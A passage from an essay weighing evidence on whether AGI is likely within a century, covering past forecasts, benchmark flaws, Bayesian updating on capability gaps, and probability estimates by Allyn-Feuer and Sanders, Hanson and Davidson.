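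This is a good record, but a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is easy to get right, since it is correct whether the thing arrives in 2028 or never. Brooks also grades himself, and one of his grades is debatable. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks replies that Waymo's remote staff still intervene, so the technology that companies promised has not arrived. Yet he chose to count services like Waymo's when he graded the prediction about 50 cities. By that looser standard, his 2032 date was at least seven years too late.

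Brooks's correct predictions mostly concern how fast companies can put machines to work in streets and homes. He argues that people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. His record supports skepticism about machines doing physical work in the near term, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon a computer will be able to do a given intellectual task.

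### Optimism that failed

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, though he allowed that deep learning might take ten years rather than five to overtake them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores his forecast as a miss. It also scores three forecasts for 2025 as misses: Musk's, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The only one of its five settled forecasts that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

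Marcus publicly offered to bet against Musk's forecast. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, he says an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus turned out to be right, but he won no money because Musk never accepted the bet.

Some forecasts missed their deadlines by only about a year or less. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of its new code, so Amodei's forecast came true about a year late, at least at his own company. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast, made with 60% confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof in September 2026.

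Forecasts that AI would take over whole jobs have fared worse. Researchers at Berkeley built a benchmark in 2026 to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed only about a quarter of the assignments, which came from working professionals. In these examples, optimists have been most accurate about well-defined problems that a computer can work on alone.

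### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

A bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made on December 30, 2024 is still open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks that will decide it. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

The list requires AI to follow a new film well enough to know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, and write obituaries of New York Times quality. AI would also have to learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. Other tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer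 can check. The list includes no physical tasks.

A panel of judges will decide, and it can give credit for a task nobody has attempted if AI could do it at a reasonable cost, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The mathematical task is now more precise and requires the system to translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

Neither side has announced a settlement, and by Marcus's count GPT-6 Astra manages one or two of the tasks. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI has since become much better at games and formal proofs. But Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, and three of the tasks are the prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries. Even if AI does everything else on the list, it must also do one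 of those three with little or no human help. Marcus could therefore win even if AI can do nearly everything most capable people can do. His win would also be no evidence of what AI will be unable to do in 2035, much less 2126.

### Does passing a test show the capability?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered composition, the skill of building a scene from its parts. When Marcus asked it to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters, it failed four times in a row. He points out that the bet's prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or similar ones. The model also failed on Alexander's own harder prompt, which included a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

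Image models have kept improving. In 2022 Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what they got wrong. Willison (2026) shows an image from April 2026 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican. One picture doesn't refute Marcus's prediction that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Landgrebe and Smith have similar doubts about benchmarks in general. One of their objections is that training data may be contaminated with test questions. In one study, researchers hid incorrect answer options from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.

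They also cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 19 points too high on average.

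Their main example of a flawed test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best models scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

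Tests that reject correct solutions make models look less able than they are, while contamination makes them look more able. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If no model could pass these without having memorized the official solution, the highest score possible without memorization would be about 84%, and models at 80% would be close to it. But a model that has memorized the official solutions can pass the flawed problems too, because the tests were written to accept those solutions. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low overall.

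Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer version that draws on private code. They acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. They also concede that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that machines can't have it. Better evidence comes from problems that could not have been in the training data, such as newly generated planning problems and open questions in mathematics, and models have made progress on both.

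Even an accurate score may not show that a system is ready for a job. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the leader of a Princeton group that evaluates agents warns that the public often takes rising scores to mean that agents are about to replace workers. The group tries to measure what else matters when companies use agents.

### Moving the goalposts

Alexander accuses skeptics of moving the goalposts. In his account, a skeptic shows that a new model fails at simple tasks and says these tasks need true intelligence. When a larger model does them, the skeptic finds slightly harder tasks and says the same about those.

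Marcus answers that the particular questions were always examples of a general weakness. Enthusiasts have shifted their position too. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many unfamiliar situations, and that others have since redefined it as high benchmark scores or economically useful work. Marcus adds in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that for 25 years he has heard researchers promise to fix the problem next year with a little more data.

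Both complaints have some basis. Metaculus once chose four tests for "weakly general" AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that by February 2026 models had met three of them, including a Winograd test, and only a classic Atari game remained. Few people would call GPT-3 or GPT-4 generally intelligent because of the tests they passed. This suggests that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence, so it is reasonable to replace them with better ones.

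But if a failure at counting trophies was evidence that language models lack a world model, then later success at such questions must be at least some evidence that they have one. A skeptic who dismisses the success as uninformative should also give up the failure as evidence. The fairest course is to say in advance what result would change one's mind, as Marcus did with the ten tasks. As a more general test, he has also suggested measuring how long it takes to find a clear failure. He found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he expects finding them to be much harder with real AGI.

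### What a fair sample would need

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often skeptics are wrong. People remember the claim that a machine disproved two years later and forget the many correct ones, such as that no robot would be doing the laundry by 2020. Skeptics also look for tasks that current models fail at, so their lists contain only failures that later models might fix. And a claim that AI will *never* do something can be settled only by being proved wrong, so skeptics will have lost every settled claim of this kind.

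Optimistic forecasts are selected in a similar way. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Five settled cases are also too few to give a meaningful success rate.

A fair sample would need a rule for choosing claims that doesn't depend on how they turned out, such as including every dated prediction that a certain group of researchers published in 2018. Each claim would need a deadline, a standard for success, and a grader other than the forecaster. The sample would also have to include claims that are still open and separate physical tasks from those a computer can do alone.

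AI can reach one capability on a list well before another. The list in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, drawn up in advance, included both a gold medal in the mathematics olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash and stack dishes at close to human speed. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. At the end of that year, some of the best household robots still failed about half of their attempts at simpler chores.

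*hurtling through 2026* comes closer to a fair test of one forecaster. Its author chose five areas, including game design and mathematics, and named two tasks in each, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If those estimates were right, AI should be expected to do about five of the ten tasks. The author scored all ten with a lot of help from AI models, which are not ideal judges of their own abilities.

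Even a perfect sample could test the century claim only indirectly, because no forecast about electronic computers is yet a hundred years old.

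## How much a missing capability should change a forecast

When a skeptic finds something that today's AI systems can't do, how much that should change their forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how surprising the failure would be if AGI were close.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

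odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive at the start of 2000. Of those who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, compared with under 6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is about 10, so learning that the person was at least 75 multiplies the odds of their dying that year by ten. But the probability rises only from 0.9% to 8%, because it was low to begin with.

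If a failure is equally probable whether AGI is near or far, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A failure counts against early AGI only to the extent that it would be less probable if AGI were near. Every system before AGI lacks something AGI needs, whether AGI is three years away or three hundred, so knowing only that something is missing doesn't change the odds. Which capability is missing does matter. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

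The likelihoods have to come from judgment, because AGI has never arrived and there is no record of what systems lack shortly before it does. In other scientific work, researchers can often design an experiment so that everyone agrees on the likelihoods.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within 20 years, 35% in 20 to 100 years, and 25% later or never. She then learns that current systems fail at some task. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this failure today if AGI is less than 20 years away, and a higher chance if it is further off. To update, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the failure under that timeline, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 100%.

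| | Within 20 years | 20 to 100 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Chance of seeing the failure | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Probability after the failure | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Chance that the gap then closes within 18 months | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the gap closes | 55% | 34% | 11% |

The failure lowers the chance of AGI within 20 years by nine percentage points, but the chance of AGI within a century falls only from 75% to 69%. Today's systems would probably have this weakness whether AGI was 60 years away or 200, so the failure is weak evidence for either timeline over the other.

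A single failure would bring this forecaster to the century claim only if it raised "later or never" from 25% to more than 50%. To do that, the failure would have to be more than three times as probable under "later or never" as under AGI within a century. Since no probability can exceed 100%, she would have to believe that if AGI were coming within a century, there was less than a one-in-three chance of seeing the failure today, and it is hard to think of a failure like that.

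If the gap is still open after 18 months, her figure for AGI within 20 years should drop from 31% to about 22%. She gives the gap a 28% chance of closing in that time, which would raise her figure to 55%, and a 72% chance of staying open. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 31%, her current figure. A consistent forecaster's current figure always equals this average, so one who would move toward later dates if a gap stayed open has to move toward earlier ones if it closed.

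Skeptics sometimes find it hard to say what would change their forecasts. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a commenter asked TsviBT (2023) whether there was a specific thing that would shorten the forecast substantially if a language model could do it within three years. TsviBT began by replying that meeting people's standard for "specific" seemed frustrating. This is understandable, since it is hard to design a test for an ability such as forming new concepts.

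### What drives the answer

The next table shows the forecast with one input changed at a time. Each result lists three probabilities: that artificial general intelligence arrives within 20 years, that it arrives in 20 to 100 years, and that it arrives later or never.

| Change to the example | After the failure | After the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 / 38 / 31 | 55 / 34 / 11 |
| Failure almost certain in every case (0.95, 0.98, 0.99) | 39 / 35 / 26 | 63 / 29 / 8 |
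| Failure surprising if AGI is near (0.15, 0.70, 0.95) | 11 / 45 / 44 | 26 / 53 / 21 |
| Closing the gap means less (0.50, 0.40, 0.30) | 31 / 38 / 31 | 39 / 38 / 23 |
| Different starting point (10%, 30%, 60%) | 7 / 29 / 64 | 20 / 42 / 38 |

The second row shows a typical weak example, a failure that nearly everyone would expect at this stage. The third shows the kind a skeptic needs, a failure that should already have disappeared if AGI were near. The fourth covers gaps that a company closes with practice on similar questions, which is less informative than a general improvement. The last row describes someone who already accepts the century claim. The failure barely changes this person's forecast, so most of their confidence must come from somewhere else. If the gap closes, their probability of "later or never" falls below 50%.

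The reasoning models of 2025 are a real example of an informative failure. Some people had expected that training models on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers, would also make them good at tasks such as booking a flight or organizing an event. At first, it did not. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that this led a senior staff member at an AI company to expect AGI later, because he had already seen such a transfer as one plausible path to very rapid progress.

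Wiblin (2026), who hosted that episode, says that forecasts in the second half of 2025 moved even later than they had been before reasoning models appeared. That shift makes sense only if the disappointing transfer was stronger evidence than the gains in mathematics and coding. By January 2026, many people thought new agents were already overcoming the problem.

### Long lists of failures

Additional failures can strengthen the case if they are independent. If the forecaster saw ten independent failures, each with the probabilities in the first example, the probability she gives to AGI within 20 years would fall from 40% to about 1%, and the probability she gives to "later or never" would rise to 68%.

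An AI model's failures are seldom independent. Ten examples of a model forgetting what a user told it last week may all come from a lack of lasting memory. If so, once we have seen the first, the other nine are almost certain whether AGI is near or far, so they give us almost no further reason to change the forecast.

How a critic found the failures also matters. A critic who tries hundreds of prompts and publishes the five worst answers would have a list for any imperfect system, so Marcus's suggestion of measuring how long it takes to find failures is more useful than another list.

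### Four questions about a capability

If AGI doesn't need a capability that AI lacks, its absence is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If a better prompt, a tool or a newer model fixes the failure, it was never evidence of a lasting limit. If scores are rising, the gap may close soon. And if there is no reason for the gap to last for decades, it can't support a claim that AGI is decades away.

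| | Counting letters in a word | Continual learning | Robot dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AGI need it? | Barely | For many jobs, unless notes and files are enough | Only if AGI includes physical work |
| Does the failure persist? | No, a short program solves it | Partly | Yes |
| Are scores rising? | Yes, most current models can do it | Yes, in small experiments | Yes, from a low level |
| Is there a reason it should last for decades? | No | No clear one | Possibly, the shortage of touch data |

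Language models' failure to count letters became a popular example because it looked so stupid. Models receive text as tokens, so a word like "strawberry" may reach them as two or three chunks rather than as separate letters. A model can get around this by spelling the word out first. The failure was mainly evidence about how developers feed text to models.

Continual learning is a much stronger example. In his June 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website, Patel gave it even odds by 2032, although he saw no obvious way to add it to current models. He pointed out that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. A lot can change in that time, even when nobody can yet describe the solution.

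Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people learn on the job mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that models can do this through reinforcement learning, but that they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He considers both differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Another commenter, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, gave even odds by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to be speeding up research by then. All three accepted that the gap was real, but their dates differed by only a few years and none was near a century away.

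Patel later argued that AI companies' spending was evidence that models would not soon learn on the job. The companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and he called this pointless if models would soon learn such skills at work (Dwarkesh, 2025). This is a good likelihood argument, since we would expect more of that spending if such models were not near. But companies also need products to sell this year, so they might spend the money either way.

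Robot dexterity does best on the second and fourth questions. The problem has lasted for decades, and Brooks has given a specific reason to expect it to continue, the lack of touch data. If AGI is defined to include physical work, this is good evidence against AGI arriving within ten years.

The third question needs care because an all-or-nothing score can hide progress. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%. Someone who looked only at whole-task results would see years of failure followed by a sudden leap. A 2023 study by Rylan Schaeffer and others, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that some apparently sudden gains in language models became smooth when researchers used a finer measure.

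### When AGI needs a new idea

Many skeptics argue that the missing capability will take a new idea, not just a larger model. Even if they are right, that doesn't establish a date for AGI, and the wait for a new idea is hard to forecast because there is no trend line to extend.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* tries to do it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. Applied to the wait for a breakthrough, a simple version of the rule gives:

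chance of a breakthrough within the next *s* years = *s* / (*t* + *s*)

Here *t* is the time since the last breakthrough of that size. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years ago, so an equally important advance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The post dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance of that size has a 50% chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The same formula applies to neural networks, which the post dates to the 1950s.

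| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 53% | 92% |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | 38% | 86% |
| As large as neural networks | about 70 | 13% | 59% |

Even in the last row, the breakthrough is more likely than not to arrive within a century. By this rule, someone who thinks AGI is unlikely within a century would need to show that it requires either a breakthrough more fundamental than neural networks or several large advances, one after another.

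The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats the present as a random moment in the wait and because people choose the landmarks in hindsight. The post's list includes training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and starting from either would give a shorter wait. A new advance may also be as important as the transformer and still fail to provide what AGI needs.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the number of researchers usually grows enough to make up for later breakthroughs being harder, as the easy ideas are found first, and that in AI it has grown unusually fast. Much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT, about five years, went into building larger systems, but companies already have the computers to try a new method at full size.

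A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues the opposite. If language models won't lead to AGI, the commenter sees no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't produced one. This reasonably supports the near-term claim, but it gives no reason to expect the wait to last until 2126. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger skeptical view, in which language models can neither become AGI nor invent a method that leads to it. People would then have to make the breakthrough without much help, but they made every breakthrough in the table that way.

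Most of the capability gaps that closed in the last section's examples did so in less than ten years. Even the 32 years between Dreyfus's remark and a chess program beating the world champion is less than a third of a century. These examples don't show how long a gap typically lasts, because they leave out gaps that are still open. Robot manipulation was already a well-known problem when Moravec wrote about it in 1988, and it remains unsolved 38 years later. It would have to stay unsolved for another hundred years to support the century claim.

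### Trends that leave out the missing capability

Optimists can make the opposite mistake by extending a benchmark trend to AGI when the benchmark does not test the missing capability. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, while human experts score around 90%. A straight line through the two GPT scores would have reached the expert score about three months later. That would have been a fair forecast of MMLU scores but a poor forecast of when AI could do an expert's job, which involves months of work that multiple-choice questions do not test.

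The ARC tests show how forecasts can be wrong in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 70% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 but close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 a month later, which could not have been predicted from the trend on the earlier test. Another model then passed 60% on the new test within six months, so it was also wrong to take the weakness as a sign of a long delay.

An average score can also hide a missing capability. On the Hendrycks definition of AGI, the total score of a system with no lasting memory might rise steadily for years and then stop at 90%.

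METR's time horizons are a better basis for extrapolation because they cover many tasks, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note that the growth is exponential "according to this metric". Tasks that take a few hours are a weak test of whether an agent improves over months in a job. Success on projects that take a person six months would be much stronger evidence, because few people could finish such a project without learning along the way.

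Skeptics often reply to such graphs that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that this is technically true, since nothing can grow forever. But we can't infer from this whether the curve will flatten below or above the level of AGI. Early data help little, because on the standard S-curve the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

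A stronger objection is that what has been driving the trend may not last. Patel wrote in 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would end this growth by about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expects the easy ideas for improving them to run out. He concluded that the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after this decade.

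This is one of the better arguments for giving substantial weight to dates after 2040. It gives weaker support to the claim that AGI is unlikely within a century, because even a 1% chance each year would give AGI a 63% chance of arriving within a hundred years.

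## Estimates that put the probability of AGI low

A 1% annual chance of AGI is an assumption, and several people have tried to calculate the probability instead. One method multiplies the probabilities of everything that has to go right. Another divides the progress still needed by the past rate of progress, and a third counts the years in which researchers have already failed to build it.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

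In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the term "transformative AGI" for AI that meets the contest's definition, which they read strictly. The systems must be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043, at a cost of no more than $25 an hour, which has to cover robot bodies and a share of training. Human-level AI that wrote best-selling books and well-cited papers would not count if it took enormous computing power to run.

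Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column repeats the calculation for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms that transformative AGI needs | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can master jobs more quickly than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
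| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The lowest figure, 16%, depends on how much computing the human brain does. Earlier estimates started from about 10¹⁵ signals a second between brain cells and counted each as one operation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by about 1,000, because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and they count the computation that determines whether it fires. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.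 A leading AI chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk, so matching a brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

AGI might need much less or much more computing than a brain. The paper gives a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or less up to 10²⁵ or more. It then estimates how much more computing a dollar will buy.

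| Operations per second AGI needs | Improvement needed in computing per dollar | Chance of that improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10 times | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 times | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | More than 10,000 times | Treated as zero |

A tenth of each chance adds up to 15.6%, which the paper rounds to 16%. This figure is sensitive to small choices. The 16% excludes borderline cases, such as a system that needs 10¹⁷ operations a second and would cost almost exactly $25 an hour with a tenfold improvement. Including these cases would raise the figure to about a quarter.

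The 40% for fast learning comes from the observation that people learn most skills by trying, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef that improves after each soufflé can't bake a hundred of them one after another any faster than a person can. People take 20 to 30 years to learn complex jobs, so an AGI invented in the late 2030s would need a shortcut to master nearly all of them by 2043. The 46% for chips and power reflects uncertainty about how many silicon wafers the world will need. Manufacturing 100,000 would be easy, but manufacturing a billion would be nearly impossible.

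Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps almost always produces a low number. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds" and ask whether it is fair.

### Are the ten steps separate?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for Donald Trump to show how such a calculation can go wrong. Silver listed six stages between Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories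 and power plants far faster than today's world does.

Commenters doubted that the paper's probabilities were fully conditional on the earlier steps. The paper gives war a 30% chance of derailing AGI, mainly because China might invade Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. But an earlier step assumes that chip production has already grown massively, and by then much of it might be outside Taiwan. Sanders conceded that the estimate might rely too heavily on where chips are made today.

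Another objection was that success in one step can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could get useful work out of mediocre robots. One commenter compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring every number to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of one half. Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional, which answers a complaint about correlation but not this one. The cost step does let efficient software make up for expensive chips, but missing any step in the table still counts as failure.

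The list also contains five things that could delay AGI and none that could speed it up. A commenter proposed three that could speed it up: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline, the probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called this a very reasonable change. If the paper is right that the world would usually miss the deadline by decades, 5% may be too high. But even 1% each gives a total of about 3%, well above the limit in the paper's title.

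### The 2023 assumptions in 2026

GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games allow a rough check of the cost step. Its best run cost about $340 a game. At the paper's 2023 prices, $340 buys about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which a brain would perform in five seconds or less by the paper's estimate. Even if computing is now five times cheaper, $340 buys the equivalent of under half a minute of brain activity, far less than a person needs to learn and finish one of these games. The paper's 50% chance that AGI would need more computing than a brain now looks too high for work done at a computer, although Astra still cost about 26 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human testers.

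The paper's doubts about algorithms have held up only in part. In 2023 it listed four tasks that AI had failed to master despite years of work: walking, driving, radiology and simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but hospitals still employ radiologists. The paper also called language models "woefully unreliable". They have since become much more reliable, though reliability is still a problem on long research tasks.

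Astra also learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. That counts only weakly against the 40% estimate for fast learning, because a computer can rerun a game as many times as needed. Sanders said he struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor through trial and error on thousands of children at once.

Raising both the cost step and the learning step to 80%, with the rest unchanged, would increase the estimate from 0.4% to 4%. Also removing the robot step would increase it to almost 7%. These estimates are still low, mainly because of the deadline and the remaining steps rather than any known limit on AI.

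Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that AGI is possible and likely to arrive eventually. Their estimate for 2100 is 41%, higher than their estimate for 2043, because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have decades to learn every job, and because a war or a depression would probably delay AGI rather than stop it permanently. If the yearly chance were constant between 2043 and 2100 and stayed the same afterwards, the total would pass 50% in about 2119. By their strict definition, then, AGI is somewhat unlikely by 2100 but about as likely as not within a hundred years, so their paper does not support the claim that AGI is unlikely within a century.

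### Hanson's question about the last 20 years

The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, reached a much later date with a simpler method. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. At a conference in 2012, he asked people with 20 years in the field how far it had come toward human-level ability in that time. They said it had come about 5% to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. He kept asking researchers about their own specialties until 2017.

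If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, then:

years remaining = 20 / *f* − 20

If 20 years of progress covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the full distance would take 200 years at the same rate, of which 180 remain. If it covered 5%, the full distance would take 400 years, of which 380 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and later wrote that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. The answers varied widely, as this selection shows.

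| Researcher and specialty | Year | Progress in 20 years | Years remaining at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |

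Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier. This was sensible, because researchers looking back could otherwise redefine a field to fit whatever had succeeded.

The weak point is the assumption of constant speed. A field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need 380 more years at constant speed, but only about 39 if its speed had doubled every decade and continued to do so. In an early summary, AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent had noticed any acceleration. By 2017, four of the nine respondents whose answers on this point are known had noticed it.

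A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same division to 107 answers and got a median of 36 years from 2020, compared with 372 years from Hanson's data. Two-thirds of the researchers said progress was accelerating.

Hanson pointed out that his respondents all had at least 20 years of experience. When AI Impacts counted only respondents with that much experience, the median rose to 142 years, though just eight people qualified. For those with less than ten years in their field, the median was 24. Newcomers may exaggerate recent progress, but the same pattern would appear if most of the progress really was recent, because veterans average it with the slow years before.

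Language has provided the clearest test so far. Cardie's 20% was the table's most optimistic estimate for an unfinished field, and it still implied that human-level language processing would take until 2093. Ten years after she gave it, people were having long conversations with chatbots about almost any subject. Robotic grasping is still far from human level, as Dollar's answer suggested it would be.

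AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports another reason for his view. He thinks AI is unlikely to arrive through a few large leaps, because citation counts suggest that no academic field advances that way. But more frequent small advances can also speed up progress.

Most of the answers Hanson collected imply more than a hundred years, so his calculation supports the century claim, but only if AI keeps progressing at its average speed of the 1990s and 2000s. Several of these fields have already progressed much faster than that.

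### Counting the years without AGI

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. His report, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, treats each year as a trial that could have produced AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human, so robots are not required.

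The method adapts a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first trial and lowers it a little after each failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is:

1 / (300 + *n*)

After 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. For the year after that, it is 370/371. In the product of 100 such fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

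369/370 × 370/371 × … × 468/469 = 369/469 = 79%

That leaves a 21% chance of AGI within the next hundred years, which is the century claim in numbers.

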